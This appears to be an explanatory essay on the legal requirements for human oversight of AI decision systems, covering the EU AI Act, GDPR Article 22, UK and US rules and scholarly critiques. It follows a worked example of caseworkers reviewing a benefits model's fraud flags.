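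Paragraph 5 adds a rule for systems that use faces or other physical features to identify people at a distance. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The rule does not apply to police, border or asylum work where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, so the people most likely to need this protection may not get it. The meaning of "separately" also matters, because in the Detroit case the second check only repeated the first one's mistake.

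### How the duties divide

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, which covers deployers, the benefits office would have to follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. It would also have to tell claimants that it uses the system. If it had reason to think the system presented a risk even when staff followed the instructions, it would have to suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities.

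The office would also have to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". An inspector could argue that a caseworker who has only a few minutes per file lacks the necessary support. But the article sets no minimum time or maximum caseload, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

Laux and Ruschemeier think that this division of duties between providers and deployers fits the causes of automation bias badly. Only Article 14 mentions the bias, and its duties fall on the provider, who controls the interface and the instructions. The deployer controls the workload and the working environment, which also affect the bias. They therefore read Article 26 as also obliging deployers to make staff aware of the bias, as far as deployers control its causes. This reading is plausible, but no court has confirmed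 it.

They also see a perverse incentive. A provider that fears a penalty for over-reliance could fill the screen with warnings that its output may be wrong, so that staff reject more of it. The provider would look compliant, but staff would make more mistakes by rejecting good advice, leaving the deployer with losses and some people worse off.

Under Article 43, suppliers of systems for benefits, education, employment, policing and most other listed uses make the first assessment of their own compliance, and only biometric systems may need an independent assessor. The supplier of the benefits model would therefore declare that people can oversee it effectively, possibly without having watched a caseworker use it.

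Public deployers must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. The assessment must describe how they will carry out human oversight, but they do not have to measure whether that oversight works. The IAPP article reports that many deployers treat the whole subject as the vendor's job, which leaves them without evidence of how they use and monitor their systems.

National market surveillance authorities can investigate afterwards. Since the amendment, equality bodies and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain a system's documentation through these authorities, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. This helps claimants, who could not demand the supplier's technical files themselves. But fines may not deter a public office, because each member state decides how far its public bodies can be fined.

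### The draft standard and the Spanish guide

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not define words such as "effectively", and European standards bodies are writing technical standards to fill the gap. Standards are voluntary, but if the Commission accepts one and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law.

The draft standard on human oversight is now prEN 18229-3, though older references give the number prEN 18229-1. In February 2026, prEN 18229-1 still covered logging, transparency and human oversight, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The committee has since split that draft and moved human oversight to Part 3. The current Part 1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging. The German standards body, DIN, published the Part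 3 draft as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took public comments until 7 October 2026.

The DIN contents list is more specific than Article 14. The draft has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. Others cover overloaded overseers, situations where no person could intervene in time, and limits on the risk that remains when a provider leaves oversight measures to the deployer. A clause on biometric systems covers keeping the reviewers independent of each other, which might have helped in Detroit.

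The standard could still change a lot before it is final. A related draft on quality management failed its vote in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. The ETUC newsletter also notes that the committee does not intend ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard, to provide a presumption of compliance with the Act.

Spain's AI regulator, AESIA (2025), published a non-binding guide to Article 14 without waiting for the standard. The guide makes practical recommendations, using the example of a system that proposes how much aid to give families. Its most useful idea is a "forced error" mode, in which the system is set to produce some wrong outputs during testing and training. For example, it might propose an amount that does not match a family's income, which the official should notice and correct. The supplier builds this mode, and the deployer uses it to find out how well staff supervise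 the system.

AESIA limits forced errors to test environments to avoid causing real mistakes. But staff there know they are being tested and may have no backlog, so claims planted in live work would give better evidence.

The guide is weaker on workload. It accepts that there are often too many actions for a person to check each one, yet it usually recommends doing so in high-risk uses, even when the volume is high. It also explains the rule on automation bias as a reminder that the people who interact with the system have final responsibility. That reminder would not help a reviewer who has 42 seconds per case, and it would leave them with the blame.

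### Proving that oversight works

Awareness is a state of mind, so an inspector cannot observe it directly. Laux and Ruschemeier expect some providers to treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice. They argue that this is not enough, because Article 14 demands effective oversight and a notice may change nothing. On their reading, staff over-reliance on a system could be evidence that the provider or deployer had failed in its duty.

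It would be hard to prove that staff had over-relied on the system. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a single decision is rarely enough. In the benefits example, even careful caseworkers uphold 20% of wrong flags, so a claimant who proves that staff upheld one wrong flag has proved little about the office. How staff handled ten randomly chosen wrong flags would be much stronger evidence. Staff in the hurried office would uphold at least nine about 74% of the time, and staff in the careful office about four times in a million. But a claimant has only one file, so the office, a court or a regulator would have to collect the ten.

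Those ten files would still not show the cause, because the claims may have been so misleading that staff would have refused them without any flag. To rule this out, someone would have to compare decisions on similar claims with and without the model, and Laux and Ruschemeier think that re-creating the conditions afterwards would usually cost too much. They expect courts to rely instead on expert witnesses, who could examine what staff had learned about automation bias and check the system's time stamps for suspiciously quick decisions. In earlier cases where the science was uncertain, the EU's Court of Justice considered experts' credentials and whether they worked for public or private institutions.

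When people disagree about the right answer, it can be hard to say whether an overseer relied too much on a tool. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a recruitment tool's supplier treats a selection rate for women below 80% of the men's rate as a sign of unfairness. The tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. Selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer could reasonably conclude that the process was fair and accept the result, and a court applying EU discrimination law would not be bound by the supplier's threshold.

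*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways that inspectors could check compliance. The first is a checklist, which covers whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias, whether the overseer has had training, and whether there is a stop button. The hurried office could meet all three requirements and still wrongly stop 440 payments a month.

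The second way is to watch overseers work for a set time and count how many wrong outputs they notice and correct. This gives much better evidence, but it requires people who know how to run such studies, and the results may not apply to another office. Inspectors, like certifiers, would also have to decide when to repeat the test. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two ways, with measurement where a checklist gives no clear result.

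This would not catch the hurried office, whose checklist is clear but misleading. A better trigger for measurement would be a warning sign in the results, such as staff almost never overriding a model known to make many mistakes. Measurement is also easier for some services. If reading a file takes ten minutes, 120 planted claims would take the benefits office 20 hours of caseworkers' time over six months, plus preparation time. Measurement would be much harder for a hospital department that sees a dangerous error once a year.

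Without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always justify its choice afterwards. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the European standard refer to current research on how people work with AI. This would keep the standard up to date but would also give each side in a dispute more studies to argue over.

### A framework for effective oversight

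*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a seminar at the German research centre Dagstuhl, tries to define what inspectors should look for. Laux, Langer and Baum are among its many contributors, so it develops their earlier work rather than independently supporting it. It defines oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce its risks, and calls oversight effective if harm becomes less likely and less severe.

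The framework describes three increasingly demanding standards. The lowest requires people to take over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. The next requires them to detect and correct its errors. The highest, synergy, requires them to trust correct outputs as well as intervene on wrong ones.

The careful office reached synergy in the earlier comparison, but the hurried office did not. The hurried office makes 490 wrong decisions a month, against 530 for the model alone and 374 for caseworkers alone. Its staff catch 50 of the model's 490 wrong flags, so honest claimants are harmed less than if the model decided alone. On a generous reading of the definition, this oversight is effective. An inspector therefore needs to know what the office should be compared with. The unchecked model is too low a standard when the same caseworkers might do better without it.

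The framework is more helpful on who should do the overseeing. It separates the people who do a task with the AI from the people who oversee that work, and distinguishes three kinds of oversight:

- Real-time oversight corrects single outputs before they cause harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on a patient.
- Systemic oversight looks for patterns over many cases and leads to changes in the model, the staffing or the procedure.
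- Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts, for example when a hospital's compliance officer uses patients' reports to demand that the supplier retrain a model.

In a benefits office, a caseworker who sees wrong flags one at a time may never notice that people with irregular earnings get far more of them, but a manager with the monthly figures could. Article 14 of the EU AI Act allows for oversight of these overall patterns, but a reader who pictures oversight as one person with a stop button might hire people only to review individual cases.

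### When a person's involvement counts

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects that is based solely on automated processing. There are exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law, and explicit consent. An obvious way for an organisation to avoid the article is to have an employee sign each decision.

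The Court of Justice limited this solution in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated scores, and banks decided whether to lend. The referring German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it.

Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could meet its oversight duties under the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. The hurried office, where staff accept 91% of flags, looks much like the banks in the SCHUFA ruling. Caseworkers in the careful office accept 35%, so they can more plausibly claim to make the decisions themselves. The comparison is not exact, since the ruling concerned a score that one company sold to others. The law may also change, because in November 2025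 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR, partly to make automated decisions easier to use in contracts.

Britain rewrote its version of the article in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions came into force in February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. Guidance on AI from the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, predates the Act but describes meaningful involvement well. Under the guidance, reviewers must have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, must weigh it with other information, and must not apply it routinely.

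The legal test for human involvement requires more than a signature, but failing it now has milder consequences. Most solely automated decisions are lawful in Britain unless they rely on sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. An office has a reason to exaggerate its caseworkers' involvement, because admitting that the model decides would mean giving claimants these rights.

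The United States has no general law of this kind. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025 to replace a 2024 memorandum, covers federal agencies. It applies its strictest rules to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An AI system's flag could be a principal basis even if a caseworker made the final decision, so requiring human approval does not by itself exempt an agency from the rules.

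For these uses, agencies must test the AI before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, ensure suitable human oversight, and offer people human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. They had until April 2026 to do this, and must stop using AI that does not comply. However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if it would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations. The memorandum also replaced an earlier one, and a later administration could replace it just as easily.

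| Rule | When it applies | What follows if the person only signs |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Listed high-risk uses, from December 2027 | A possible breach by the provider, the deployer or both, though hard to prove |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decisions based solely on automated processing | The decision needs a contract, a law or consent to justify it |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Usually lawful, but people gain rights to comment, contest and have a person intervene |
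| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal AI whose output is a principal basis for a significant decision | The agency must correct the problem, stop using the AI or waive the requirement |

### Ben Green's objection

All four rules are based on the assumption that a suitable person, properly placed, can make a risky tool acceptable. Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some required that staff be able to override the machine, and some required meaningful human involvement.

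Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies require, for the reasons that earlier experiments on automation bias suggest. Green also argues that the policies do harm, because they make governments and the public feel safe about tools that nobody should have adopted. In the benefits example, three in four of the model's flags are wrong, and few boards would let such a model stop payments by itself. The same model looks acceptable once the supplier can promise that a caseworker reviews every flag, and when honest people lose their payments, the supplier and the board can both blame the caseworker.

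The careful office is a counterexample to the strongest form of the first objection. Its staff do better with the same inaccurate model than they would alone, wrongly stopping 98 honest claims a month instead of 294. So human oversight can work, but the policies assume it always does.

Green's alternative therefore puts the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting a tool, the agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and could reject it. Green calls this institutional oversight, as opposed to relying on individual employees. If the hurried office had run a trial first, its board would have seen that 440 payments a month were wrongly stopped and that caseworkers did better working alone.

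The pre-deployment tests in M-25-21 and the EU's rights assessments are partial safeguards, but neither requires public approval. There are two reasons to hesitate before requiring it. Approval would need an expiry date, as a certificate does, and an agency can write a justification as mechanically as the Nimrod team wrote its safety case.

The most serious difficulty is that the existing procedure faces no such test. If caseworkers alone wrongly stop 294 payments a month, about 200 honest people lose their money for each month that a better arrangement waits for approval. An agency could reduce this harm by measuring its present performance at the same time, which it needs to do anyway to know whether the tool is an improvement. Green's rule would be easier to defend for tools that can take something away from people than for those that only speed up approvals.

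### Keeping a person regardless of accuracy

Green's test is whether oversight improves decisions, but some people would want a human decision-maker even if it did not. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that in a democracy, those who judge others should be subject to the same kind of judgment. A caseworker may one day need housing support and can imagine losing it, but a model cannot be in that position, however accurate it is. A person can also recognise that a rule does not fit a case its writers never thought of, and can answer to the claimant for the decision.

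Aziz Huq rejects a general right to a human decision in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). Human officials can be biased, inconsistent and hard to question, and Huq thinks a right to a well-calibrated machine decision would often serve people better. Suppose a future model, deciding alone, wrongly stopped 50 payments a month where careful caseworkers wrongly stop 98. Requiring human decisions would then wrongly stop payments to 48 more honest people each month, and those people might prefer to have the model decide.

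The two sides conflict less if the person can only prevent a refusal. The office could let the software approve claims alone, and stop a payment only when both the model and a caseworker agree to, after the claimant has had a chance to explain. For a given model, adding this caseworker can never increase the number of honest people who lose their payments. The claimant also gets a person who can listen and change the result. Some extra fraud gets through, since the careful caseworkers dismiss 32 correct flags a month.

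The guarantee fails if the office changes the model because a caseworker will check its flags. For example, a supplier might lower the score at which the model flags a claim, and caseworkers would then have more wrong flags to catch in the same working day.
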